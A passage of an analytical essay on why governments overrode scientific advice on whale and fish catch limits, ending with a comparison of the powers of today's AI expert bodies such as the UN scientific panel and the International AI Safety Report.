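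ICCAT followed the scientific advice for the western stock in 2008, yet the stock's increase by 2012 was barely discernible. A later assessment found that it grew by 9% between 2017 and 2020, and ICCAT raised its limit from 2,350 to 2,726 tonnes (Saving Seafood). A stock may recover slowly even when a body follows the advice, or quickly when the body has only just started to, so the size of a recovery is a poor measure of how well a body follows its scientists' advice.

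### The formula of 2022

In 2022 ICCAT adopted a harvest control rule for both stocks. The rule is part of a management procedure, which also sets what data the rule uses and when it is applied. In the preamble, ICCAT (2022) admits that it "often had difficulties" in setting limits from scientific advice, and that the scientists had difficulty giving robust advice because the data were poor.

Each area has five measures of abundance. They include surveys from the air, counts of larvae and the catch rates of Japanese longline boats. Scientists combine the five into one index and average it over three years, so that a single odd result has less effect. The formula then works in four steps:

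1. It multiplies the index by a fixed number to get a first figure for the limit. If the index is below 1, the formula squares it, so that the fleets take a smaller share of a weak stock.
2. It divides this figure by the current limit and takes the square root of the result, which makes the change smaller.
3. It caps any rise at 20% and any cut at 35%. For the first three years, ICCAT capped cuts at 10%.
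4. It leaves the limit alone if the change would be less than 1,000 tonnes in the east or 50 in the west.

Suppose an invented eastern stock has a current limit of 10,000 tonnes, and the formula's fixed number is also 10,000:

| Index | First figure (tonnes) | After the square root (tonnes) | New limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 16,000 | 12,649 | 12,000 |
| 1.10 | 11,000 | 10,488 | 10,000 |
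| 0.80 | 6,400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.60 | 3,600 | 6,000 | 6,500 |

In the last row, the first figure is 3,600 tonnes because 0.6 squared is 0.36. This figure is 0.36 times the current limit, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so the limit would fall by 40% without the cap, which reduces the cut to 35%. If the index was still 0.60 three years later, the limit would fall again, to about 4,840 tonnes. This gives fleets time to adjust, but catches from a weak stock stay well above the first figure for several years.

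Scientists tested the rule in computer simulations before the governments chose it. They built 48 versions of how the two stocks might behave and ran each one 48 times over 30 years. ICCAT wanted at least a 60% chance that each stock would end up in good condition without overfishing, and at most a 15% chance that either would fall below its limit reference point. The 15% requirement covered only the last 20 years, because some versions started with depleted stocks.

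The governments still had to decide how hard to fish, and they did so by setting the fixed number. In the east it rises every year until 2027. By then, the formula's first figure equates to fishing about twice as hard as in 2020, although the later steps slow the increase. In the west the number falls until 2030. A formula can follow agreed science exactly and still allow the fleets generous catches.

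The first eastern limit under the rule was 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025, according to the European Commission. That was 13% more than the 2022 limit. Without the square root, the rise would have been 20%, the most the rule allows. The western limit stayed at 2,726 tonnes, according to an observer's report to the body that manages southern bluefin tuna (CCSBT, 2023).

### Bargaining before the result is known

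In an ordinary year, each delegation at a catch-limit meeting knows how the scientists' figure would affect its fleet. If the figure means a cut of 35%, the countries with the most to lose have a strong reason to question the assessment or ask for a delay. When governments negotiate a formula instead, they don't yet know whether the index will be 1.60 or 0.60 in ten years. A country that asks for gentler cuts may also have to accept slower rises. All countries benefit somewhat from predictable limits, which NOAA Fisheries lists among the possible aims of such a procedure.

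Once governments have agreed on a formula, it is easiest for them to accept its result. Under ICCAT's text, the Commission "shall" adopt the limit the formula gives unless the scientists find exceptional circumstances. A government that wants a different limit must therefore reopen the agreement, and its rivals may then ask for changes of their own.

This works less well if governments can see which way the stock is moving. In 2022 the eastern stock had been growing for about a decade, so governments could expect the formula to raise the limit at first. They also still have to negotiate their shares of the total separately. As the mackerel dispute shows, governments can accept a scientific total and still declare quotas that add up to more.

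Governments can avoid following a rule in several ways. The bluefin agreement left exceptional circumstances to be defined in 2023, and the European Union and Japan both submitted revisions to that year's draft amendment (ICCAT (2023)). A review due by 2028 may adjust or replace the formula. Some flexibility is necessary, because a formula built on wrong data will keep producing wrong limits. The southern bluefin commission chose a formula in 2005 but dropped it unused after evidence emerged that fleets had been hiding large catches for years.

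Other suspensions had less to do with science. The European Union's 2008 recovery plan for cod required automatic yearly reductions in the time boats could spend fishing, but fisheries ministers froze the reductions in December 2012. The EU's Court of Justice annulled their decision three years later because they had bypassed the European Parliament, but by then the boats had already used the extra time. The whaling commission went further, accepting its Revised Management Procedure in 1994 but never using it to set a commercial catch limit.

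### A legal ceiling in the United States

In the United States, eight regional councils, whose members include fishermen and state officials, propose catch limits for federal waters. In 2006 Congress amended the Magnuson–Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, so that a council's annual limit may not exceed the fishing level its scientific committee recommends. The councils had until 2010 to comply for stocks already subject to overfishing, and until 2011 for most others.

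The scientific committee estimates the catch at which overfishing would begin, say 1,000 tonnes, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If that leaves 850 tonnes, the council can set the catch limit at 850 or lower. Councils still influence the committee's figure because they appoint its members and decide how much risk of overfishing to accept, up to 50%.

Courts can enforce the law. In 2000, even before the amendment, a federal appeals court ruled for environmental groups and rejected a summer flounder catch limit that had only an 18% chance of meeting its conservation target. Nobody could have brought a similar case against the whaling commission.

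NOAA counted 41 stocks subject to overfishing in 2007 and 40 at the end of 2010. Two years later, when the new limits were in force, the count was 29, and by the end of 2023 it was 21, or about 6% of the stocks whose status was known. The drop came when the rule took effect, which suggests that the rule caused at least part of it. But the same law also required the councils to end overfishing and hold fleets accountable for exceeding their limits, and the counts can't separate these effects. They also leave out stocks that nobody has assessed. Van Santen credits the law with making the many parties in American fisheries consult one another permanently, "with mostly positive results".

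The critics, mainly fishermen and anglers, say the law leaves too little room to spread a catch cut over several years. Gulf of Maine cod is their best example. In 2012 a new assessment found the stock far weaker than scientists had thought. The government used a clause for temporary measures to allow a catch of 6,700 tonnes that year, much more than the new assessment supported. In 2013 it cut the limit by 77%, to 1,550 tonnes. Many boats lost most of their cod income, and the stock still did not recover quickly.

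Crews also lose catches of healthy species. If cod and haddock swim together, a boat that has used up its cod quota may have to stop fishing for haddock, however plentiful they are. For stocks with little data, scientists may have nothing better than past catches on which to base a catch limit, and the margin they leave for uncertainty costs fishermen income whether or not the stock needed it. These losses are real, but critics can easily overstate them, because some of the fish left in the sea will grow, breed and add to later catches.

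The ceiling has not always been effective either. In 2017 the Commerce Department lengthened the federal recreational season for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from 3 days to 42, while acknowledging that anglers would substantially exceed their catch limit, which still complied with the scientific advice.

### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

The evidence is strongest for binding law, because the American rule covers hundreds of stocks and overfishing fell soon after it took effect. But that evidence lacks a comparison group, and the result may not carry over to international bodies, because their members can often object or leave, while the American councils answer to one government and its courts. A strict ceiling also gives governments a reason to influence the scientists' figure, since a technical revision, such as the one to Canada's reference point for northern cod, can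 remove a legal obstacle to fishing.

Outside sanctions can work faster. The bluefin limit for 2010 fell by almost a third from its planned level while the trade ban was pending, and American threats to its fishing led Japan to withdraw its objection to the whaling moratorium. In both cases the target depended on a market or fishing ground that others controlled. These are only two cases, though, and governments impose sanctions for their own reasons. The United States, for example, was enforcing a whaling moratorium that the Scientific Committee had never said was necessary.

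Having fewer parties, each with a secure share of the catch, seems to help, but it is hard to say how much. The whaling countries accepted deep cuts after they had divided the catch and two of them had sold their shares. ICCAT followed the advice sooner for western bluefin, which few countries fish, than for eastern bluefin. Van Santen reports that, within countries, many stocks recovered after governments gave fishermen tradable shares of the catch limit. But governments usually introduced the shares during a crisis, when they also had to reduce catches, so the shares may not be the only reason the stocks recovered. He adds that companies and outside investors gained the most, and that the effect on traditional fishing communities was often devastating.

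Most of the evidence so far on catch rules set in advance comes from simulations. They show that a formula can protect a stock if governments apply it, but not whether governments will. Besides bluefin, ICCAT has adopted such rules for northern albacore in 2017 and northern swordfish in 2024 (ICCAT). The bluefin rule at first raised the eastern fleets' catch limit and left the western fleets' limit unchanged. Governments will find it harder to follow when it requires them to cut a limit by 35%.

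## Why did the scientists lose?

Outside scientists first gave the Whaling Commission a figure for the sustainable catch in 1963, and the Commission took four years to bring its limit into line with their estimates. Canada's government, unlike the Commission, had no other members to persuade. But in the three and a half years after its scientists advised cutting the northern cod catch by about half, it never set a limit at the level they advised, and then it had to close the fishery.

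Writers on whaling and fisheries have blamed such delays on profit, existing fleets and jobs, voting rules, scientific uncertainty and the scientists' weakness. All five explanations could be true at once, but they imply that governments will ignore advice under different conditions, so the two cases can partly test them.

### The profit in running down a stock

Economists had long known that competing boats take too many fish. In 1962 two of them, Crutchfield and Zellner, concluded that a single owner would never reduce a stock below the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In the early 1970s the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a single owner might do so. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) sets out his argument, which Munro helped to develop.

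Suppose that catching a whale costs nothing. The owner can sell one more whale now and invest the money at a yearly rate d, or leave the whale in the sea to breed. By the logistic formula used earlier, one more whale in the sea changes the stock's yearly growth by r(1 − 2N/K) whales. If that is less than d, the owner does better to catch it. The most profitable stock size is the one at which the two returns are equal:

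r(1 − 2N/K) = d, so N = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

Economists call d the discount rate, because it also measures how much less the owner values later income. When d is zero, the best stock size is half of K, which gives the maximum sustainable yield. For a slow-growing stock with an r of 5%, a d of 2% lowers the best size to 0.3K. At a d of 10%, the formula gives a negative number, which means it pays to catch everything.

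If the stock's unhunted size is 200,000, it can yield at most 2,500 whales a year. An owner who reduces it from 100,000 to 60,000 sells 40,000 extra whales once. Invested at 2%, the proceeds earn the value of 800 whales a year, while the sustainable catch falls by only 400. At 10%, selling all 100,000 would earn the value of 10,000 whales a year, four times the most the living stock could yield. These figures assume that the extra whales do not lower the price. Clark's condition for extinction is stricter. The last animals must sell for more than they cost to catch, and the discount rate must be more than twice the stock's maximum growth rate. The 10% example falls just short because that growth rate is 5%.

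Whales usually cost more to catch as a stock shrinks, because crews have to search longer, so the owner has a reason to leave more of them alive. The table shows this effect for the same stock, assuming the cost per whale doubles whenever the stock halves and equals the selling price at 0.2K.

| Discount rate | Best stock size without catching costs | Best stock size with catching costs |
|---|---|---|
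| 0% | 0.50K | 0.60K |
| 2% | 0.30K | 0.48K |
| 5% | 0 | 0.37K |
| 10% | 0 | 0.29K |

With these costs, it no longer pays to catch the last whale, but an impatient owner would still keep the stock well below half its carrying capacity.

As a stock shrinks, the rising cost of catching what remains can discourage further fishing. This protection is much weaker when the cost hardly rises, as with fish that gather in dense schools. That was nearly the case for northern cod, which gathered in winter shoals, and for blue whales in the 1950s, when catches of fin whales covered the cost of the voyage.

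Economists still disagree about how often depletion pays. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues argued from data on real fisheries that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even at high discount rates. Clark and his colleagues replied that the answer depends on how the catch responds to fishing effort and stock size. Extinction never pays if doubling both more than doubles the catch, but otherwise some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it profitable. The estimates for one of the fisheries Grafton studied implied that doubling both would exactly double the catch, so extinction could be profitable there under some conditions.

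Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (1979), also find that when profit does not rise in proportion to the catch, extinction pays only if the stock is already small. A fleet that had overfished for some other reason could therefore reduce the stock to a size at which wiping it out was the profitable choice.

Clark's model fits whaling fairly well, because whales breed slowly and the companies could invest elsewhere. Prices also help explain who stayed in the industry. Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, cites an estimate that between 1950 and 1963 a blue whale earned an average of $3,675 if the company used it only for oil, but $11,250 if it also sold the meat. Japan, which bought the British and Dutch quotas, had a large market for whale meat.

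But the companies of the 1950s competed with each other, so even a patient one had reason to want a high limit. Clark's result, which assumes a single owner, is more useful for the years after 1962, when each country had an agreed share of the catch. The whaling countries still refused a deep cut even though nobody else could take their shares, so having a secure share had not made them patient.

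Cod grow faster, so the same reasoning supports the scientists' advice. Following it in 1989 would have reduced the fleets' catch by 110,000 tonnes that year. The Harris panel expected the lower fishing rate to eventually allow catches of at least 300,000 tonnes a year, 65,000 more than the 1989 limit. On these figures, even if the fleets had first had to give up 110,000 tonnes a year for five years, the sacrifice would have earned a return of nearly 10% a year. An owner interested only in profit would probably have accepted the advice unless very impatient or deep in debt.

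### Fleets and jobs that already exist

Many of the Newfoundland companies were in debt, and their lenders and workers could not wait until the mid-1990s for larger catches. In *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters describe how fisheries get into this position, a process they call a ratchet, following earlier work by Caddy and Gulland.

While a stock is steady, fishing settles at a level that is often already too high. A run of good years then encourages owners to buy boats and build plants, and nothing holds this investment back. When the stock returns to normal, there is strong pressure to keep all the boats, plants and jobs, and the industry asks the government for help. The government may intend its subsidies to be temporary, but they keep too many boats fishing.

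Scrapping boats can be slow even without subsidies. In the simplest version of Clark's model, the owner of a depleted stock should stop all fishing until it recovers. According to Munro and Sumaila, the economist Herbert Mohring, who had studied Alaskan fisheries, wrote to ask Clark whether he realised what chaos this would cause. Boats, crews and plant workers often had no other work. Clark accepted the point, and in 1979 he published a new version of the model with Munro and the mathematician Francis Clarke.

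If a boat has no other use, the money spent on it cannot be recovered, and running it costs only wages, fuel and repairs. The most profitable plan is then usually to let the existing boats fish until they wear out, while the stock rebuilds more slowly. A full closure is worthwhile financially only when the stock is extremely depleted, and then only for a short time. So a government that cuts a catch limit gradually is not necessarily giving in to a lobby. But the model behind this argument covers boats better than people, and Munro and Sumaila see an urgent need for research on fishermen who cannot change jobs.

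Clark and Lamberson applied this kind of analysis to the whaling fleets in *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling* (1982). Because whales breed slowly, the adjustment could take several decades.

The northern cod fishery followed the ratchet almost step by step. The industry borrowed and built in the early 1980s, the government set the 1989 catch limit to save jobs, and aid followed. Unlike in the ratchet, however, the government spent part of the aid on helping older plant workers leave the industry.

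Government buyouts of boats can make matters worse the next time a stock fails, because owners who expect to be bought out risk less by ordering too many boats in the good years.

Whaling fits the second half of the ratchet better than the first. Whale numbers do not jump from year to year, so there were no runs of good years. The companies bought more catcher boats because they were competing for a shared catch limit. Once they had the boats, they behaved as Ludwig and colleagues describe. Holdgate writes that each country wanted to keep whaling until it had earned a reasonable return on its fleet or found cheaper substitutes for whale products.

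The limits fell as those investments disappeared. Andresen reports that whales made up a sixth of the world's sea catch by weight in the 1930s and less than 0.2% of its value by 1980. The two measures differ, but the industry had clearly become much less important. It is harder to say how much this decline affected the limits, because the whales were disappearing at the same time and a lower limit cost the remaining fleets less.

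Canada's 2024 decision is harder to explain as an effort to protect an existing fleet. No large fleet depended on northern cod by then, yet the minister set a limit above the one her officials recommended. Ludwig and colleagues also argue that the prospect of wealth alone creates political power, which would explain this case. If so, the hope of future jobs may be enough to sway a government.

A closure seems easier to bear when fleets can move to other fisheries. After the Norwegian spring-spawning herring collapsed in the early 1970s, Norway kept a fishing ban for 20 years. Munro and Sumaila note that its boats and crews could readily turn to other fish. But Norway imposed the ban only after the collapse, so the case does not show that it would have acted on an earlier warning.

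### Who could block a cut?

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed what he called the law of the least ambitious programme. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), quote his conclusion that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party."

Underdal assumes that an agreement needs the consent of every state it would bind, that each state judges a proposal by its likely consequences, and that each cares only about its own gains. Suppose four governments would accept a limit of 10,000 units, but a fifth would reject any limit below 15,000. The four must choose between 15,000 and no agreement, so they accept 15,000. Underdal's law applies only when governments judge a proposal on its own merits, since payments or threats can change a reluctant state's mind. Underdal later added that a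 state can hold the others to its preferred limit only if its participation is indispensable.

According to Andresen, the law worked "unfailingly" for most of the Whaling Commission's first two decades, because the objection procedure was almost a veto despite the three-quarters rule. Such gaps between rule and practice are common. In a database of international environmental agreements cited by Hovi and Sprinz, unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of those actually used.

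The least ambitious whaling country is harder to identify. According to Peterson, one historical account mainly blames the Dutch and Norwegians, another the Japanese and Soviets, and a third the Soviets alone. The answer may depend on the issue under discussion. Andresen says Japan and the Soviet Union, which had newer ships, preferred a single total for everyone, while the other countries came to want national quotas and, failing that, the largest possible total. The law will be hard to test if observers cannot agree, even afterwards, on which country was the least ambitious.

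Hovi and Sprinz also point out that a veto does not always favour the party that wants the least regulation. Which party it favours depends on what happens if governments fail to agree. Underdal assumes that each government then does as it likes. In many organisations, however, the old rule stays in force, so a veto protects the existing rule. The Whaling Commission's voting rule, for example, protected high catch limits at first and zero limits later.

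The 1982 vote went far beyond what the whaling countries would accept. Japan gave way because of American sanctions rather than the vote. Governments were no longer judging the measure only on its merits, so the result does not contradict Underdal's law, although it shows how easily outside pressure can stop the law from applying.

Canada is the main evidence that voting rules do not generally explain why the scientists lost. No other government could veto the catch limit inside Canada's 200-mile zone, yet the minister set the 1989 limit far above the level scientists advised.

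Even at the Whaling Commission, vetoes explain only part of the result. In 1958 all five countries with Antarctic factory ships objected to the limit of 14,500 units, so those five would have rejected it by majority vote too. The members without factory ships might have imposed a lower limit if no country had been able to object. But Andresen says most of these members did some whaling of their own and feared that a stronger commission would restrict it.

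### Doubt as a reason to wait

According to Holdgate's summary of his book on the Whaling Commission, Michael Heazle argues that governments used uncertainty to support opposite policies. In the 1950s and 1960s, whaling governments said the estimates were too uncertain to justify the cost of a smaller catch. Later, a majority of governments treated the same kind of uncertainty as grounds for allowing only catches that could not possibly harm a stock. The majority borrowed this approach from the precautionary principle, which was originally about keeping pollutants out of the environment. Heazle believes that "how we choose to use" uncertainty is what matters, and that governments make that choice for political reasons.

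Tore Schweder puts more of the blame on scientists. In *Protecting whales by distorting uncertainty*, he argues that in the disputes over both fin whales and the revised procedure, some scientists exaggerated the uncertainty and the Commission carried on as before. He thinks policy swung from too much whaling to too little as a result, and could swing again because it now rests on feelings that may fade.

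Scientific uncertainty can favour fishing even if nobody exaggerates it. Botsford and Parma, in *Uncertainty in Marine Management*, describe a general tendency in fisheries to prefer short-term gains because the harm they cause is uncertain. A minister who cuts a catch limit knows roughly how many people will lose work this year, but the benefit, a larger stock, would come some years later and only if the scientists are right.

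Waiting for certainty may also be futile. Ludwig and colleagues argue that scientists cannot estimate a sustainable catch unless fishing is reduced at some point, because they need to see how the stock responds. A trial reduction would provide that evidence, but the industry would immediately lose part of its catch, with no guarantee of larger catches later. Ludwig and colleagues therefore advise governments to act before scientists agree, and warn that calls for more research may be a way to delay.

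Ludwig and his colleagues use the California sardine as their example. State scientists warned that the catch could not keep growing and asked for a yearly limit. The industry opposed the limit and found other scientists who said that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. The stock collapsed, and in 1993 Ludwig and his colleagues found experts still arguing about it.

Britain's record supports Heazle's argument. In 1955 it voted against a limit of 15,000 units, and in 1963 it sold its last Antarctic expedition. By 1972 it was supporting a ten-year ban on commercial whaling, although scientists still did not know precisely how many whales there were. British public opinion had also changed. But Andresen notes that by then opposing whaling was an easy way for a country without a whaling industry to look environmentally responsible.

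Doubt does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because governments did not fully follow the advice even after the doubt had shrunk. In Canada, the Harris panel confirmed the lower estimate of the cod stock in early 1990, but the government refused to reduce that year's limit, citing hardship. The 1991 limit was 90% above the F0.1 catch, about the same excess as in 1989, although the scientists had by then called higher catches acceptable. The Whaling Commission cut its limit by a third as soon as the outside scientists reported in 1963, but the limit remained far too high even by the Japanese scientists' more optimistic figures.

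Doubt played almost the opposite role in Canada before 1989. The department told the public too little about how uncertain its estimates were, and ministers approved high limits because they trusted those estimates. Heazle's and Schweder's arguments do not cover that kind of failure.

### How weak were the scientists?

Peterson treats the whale scientists as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and press governments to pursue the same policy aims. They competed for influence with the managers of the whaling industry and later with environmental campaigners. Peterson concludes that the scientists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before that, the managers had more influence than the scientists, and afterwards the environmentalists did.

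Peterson thinks the scientists had enough influence throughout to rule out the most extreme policies. The 1958 Dutch proposal to raise the limit back to 16,000 units may be an example, since it failed while most of the scientists were warning of a decline. It is hard to be sure, because other governments had their own reasons to reject it.

The committee of the 1950s was weak. John Gulland, one of the outside experts of the 1960s, later recalled that in 1955 "virtually no quantitative studies were being made on whale stocks" and that the scientists at the meetings had few quantitative skills. Andresen adds that the committee met infrequently and that several countries did not take part. It was also divided over the fin whale, and in 1954 it trimmed its recommendation to a figure it thought the Commission might accept.

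Access to decision makers was less of a problem, at least for the Americans. Remington Kellogg, the United States commissioner from 1949 to 1968, was a trained whale scientist, and according to Peterson, so was his successor. Andresen says Kellogg worked for years for a lower limit and national quotas, and thinks this work probably had some effect in the long run. But in the 1950s, having a scientist cast the American vote did little to lower the limit.

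Better scientists made a difference in the 1960s, when the Committee of Four gave the Commission the figures its own committee had been unable to supply. But the period of influence that Peterson identifies began when most whaling countries were leaving the Antarctic, so it is unclear how much of that influence came from the scientists' new methods and how much from weaker opposition. Their influence also did not last, since the catch limits of the early 1970s again exceeded most of their estimates.

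Unlike the whale scientists of the 1950s, the cod scientists of 1989 had quantitative methods, a single figure and direct access to the minister. They still lost, even though an outside panel soon backed their new estimate. Their huge error in previous years had damaged their credibility, which may have made the figure easier to set aside, but the minister did not dispute the number. Peterson's explanation fits the softer advice for 1991 better.

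### Comparing the two cases

Protecting existing fleets and jobs is the only explanation that fits the main decisions in both cases. The ministers and commissioners answered to people who would lose money within months if the advice was followed, while the benefits would come years later and perhaps go to others. Doubt also gave the fleets more time in both cases, especially in the 1950s, but the limits stayed above the advised level even after most of it was resolved.

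Clark's argument about profit fits whales much better than cod, because cod stocks grow fast enough that an owner can profit by waiting. Vetoes mattered at the Whaling Commission but hardly at all in Canada. A weak and divided scientific committee helps to explain the Commission's catch limits in the 1950s, but not Canada's in 1989.

The later years give some further support to the idea that scientists lost because of the economic stakes. The whaling limit for 1965/66 was 80% above what the scientists advised. Two years later, when few countries still had much whaling to protect, the limit was within the scientists' recommended range. In Canada, where some 31,000 jobs still depended on northern cod, the gap between the limits and the advice did not narrow at all before the fishery closed. This comparison is only suggestive, since by then the Commission also had better science and far fewer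 whales to argue about.

Two failures cannot show how often governments override scientific advice to protect fleets and jobs. Nearly every commercial fishery has boats, debts and workers, including those that stay within the advice, as the western bluefin fishery did in 2008. To measure the effect of jobs or debt, a researcher would need to compare fisheries that kept to the advice with fisheries that exceeded it, and choose them before knowing how they turned out.

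Ludwig and colleagues write that people "inevitably" overexploit resources, but they draw mostly on famous collapses. Their article also describes Pacific salmon, where managers had let more fish spawn and reduced catches on the high seas over the previous 30 years. Alaska then produced record catches. They say ocean conditions seem to have helped. But salmon managers still improved the stock, even though their industry also had fleets and jobs to protect.

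Two main cases are also too few to show how much each of the five explanations mattered. At the Whaling Commission, the science improved, the fleets shrank and the countries agreed on shares, all within a few years. The list may also be missing other causes. The scientists asked for very large cuts in both 1963 and 1989, and governments might have accepted smaller ones. There is little support for this in the Commission's earlier record, since eight governments objected in 1955 to a cut of 500 units, about 3% of the limit.

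## What powers do today's AI expert bodies have?

The whaling and cod scientists could recommend catch limits to governments, but most expert bodies on AI are only allowed to describe risks, and none can stop a company from releasing a model. The main ones in late 2026 are a scientific panel at the United Nations, the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act, and government testing institutes in Britain and the United States.

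| Body | Who appoints and pays | Where its data come from | May it recommend limits? | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The General Assembly appoints; the UN and donors pay for support | Existing research | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government commissioned it and set its rules | Published sources | No | No |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission selects the experts | Research, and data the Commission can demand from companies | It can send a formal alert about a model | No, but the Commission may investigate |
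| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Its own tests of models that companies share | It can suggest improvements to the company | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government | Its own tests of models that companies share | It can suggest improvements to the company | No |

### The UN panel and its first report

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General draws up a list of names after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and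 inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

The resolution provides no new money. It asks the Secretary-General to find support staff within existing resources and invites governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided their contributions are made public. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

The panel may only review existing research on civilian AI, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can therefore report that safeguards are failing, but it cannot recommend a limit on what companies may train or release. It also cannot demand data.

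The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) warns that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some companies have held back models that exceeded a risk threshold, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The panel concludes that assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".

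The panel wrote the report in three months, mostly through online meetings. It describes the report as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. It also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as how AI will affect employment and how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, but found little evidence of how well they work.

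At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). A week later, the panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports calls for adaptable rules, more cooperation and a move from abstract ethics to implementation. These general calls do not commit any government to a particular measure.

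Governments also had other priorities in Geneva. In consultations that began in January, they ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes an event later in July where experts discussed the Geneva meeting. Several thought it had gone fairly well, and credited the panel's report with giving the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion abstract. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

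The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The UN General Assembly had created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but it voted on the members in February 2026. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that the Assembly overwhelmingly approved them despite a strong American objection. Only one other country voted against them, according to *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), an opinion article critical of American policy in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

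According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. The US government is therefore best placed to act on the panel's findings, but it voted against appointing the panel's members.

### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how the first edition worked. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full editorial control. Representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record their dissent, but could not veto anything. The Irish representative,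 for example, objected that the overall tone was "excessively negative". The writers relied on published sources and had no way to use classified information or confidential company data.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025, according to the report's page and Pouget and colleagues. Another edition followed in 2026.

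Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and the UN report cites the 2026 edition for several of its main points, including the one about developer goodwill. Some experts at the Brookings event saw growing international agreement about AI risks and attributed it partly to these two reports, but some of that agreement may come from counting the same evidence twice.

### Should governments approve the findings?

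Before the UN's AI panel existed, experts and diplomats disagreed about how closely governments should be involved in its work. The best-known model for close involvement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help define its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists write the underlying report.

Pouget and colleagues recommended something similar for AI. They argued that governments are more likely to accept findings they helped produce, and that officials and scientists build useful relationships along the way. They conceded that this process would be slow and less independent, so they proposed a separate yearly report on the most advanced AI, led by independent scientists and published by another organisation. They warned that a purely scientific panel inside the UN might dilute the material on AI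 risks and still lack the political weight that government involvement brings.

In negotiations over the UN's AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. This account comes from Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He was not a neutral observer, since he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

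The richer countries mostly got what they wanted, since governments neither review nor approve the panel's reports. Governments still have some influence, because they can nominate candidates, decide appointments by vote in the General Assembly, and change the panel's terms at a review in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027.

Speed is a practical reason to keep governments at a distance. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, a roughly thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but a report that took six years would probably describe obsolete systems. Government approval can also weaken the findings. Critics have accused the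 IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

Members who are independent of governments may still have ties to industry. The UN's press release describes the members as independent of any company, but Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The limit of two members per affiliation restricts each company but not the industry as a whole. Employees of these firms may understand unreleased systems better than outsiders do, but they are also helping to assess their employers' products.

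The panel must also write most of its own rules. At the IPCC, governments decide how to handle conflicts of interest and how to prepare and review reports. The UN resolution leaves nearly all of this open, which Oweke attributes to governments' failure to agree. The title of a Tech Policy Press article by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, included in the reading list for the Brookings event, says the preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

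The panel is also not fully separate from the UN's own staff. According to Oweke, governments wanted the secretariat to draw on a group of UN agencies rather than be run by the UN's digital technology office. The office still coordinates the secretariat, and nine staff from UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the first report. To protect the panel's independence, the staff who helped draft the report answered to the panel on its content.

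The first report warns of possible catastrophic outcomes and of AI systems that people cannot reliably control, alongside findings on health, education and languages. That gives little support to the fear that a scientific UN panel would play down the risks. The fear that it would lack political weight looks better founded, given the American vote. But a larger role for governments might not have won American support, since US representatives objected to the UN dictating AI governance at all, according to Global Times. A right to approve the text would also have let any hostile government try to weaken it.

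### The EU panel and the testing institutes

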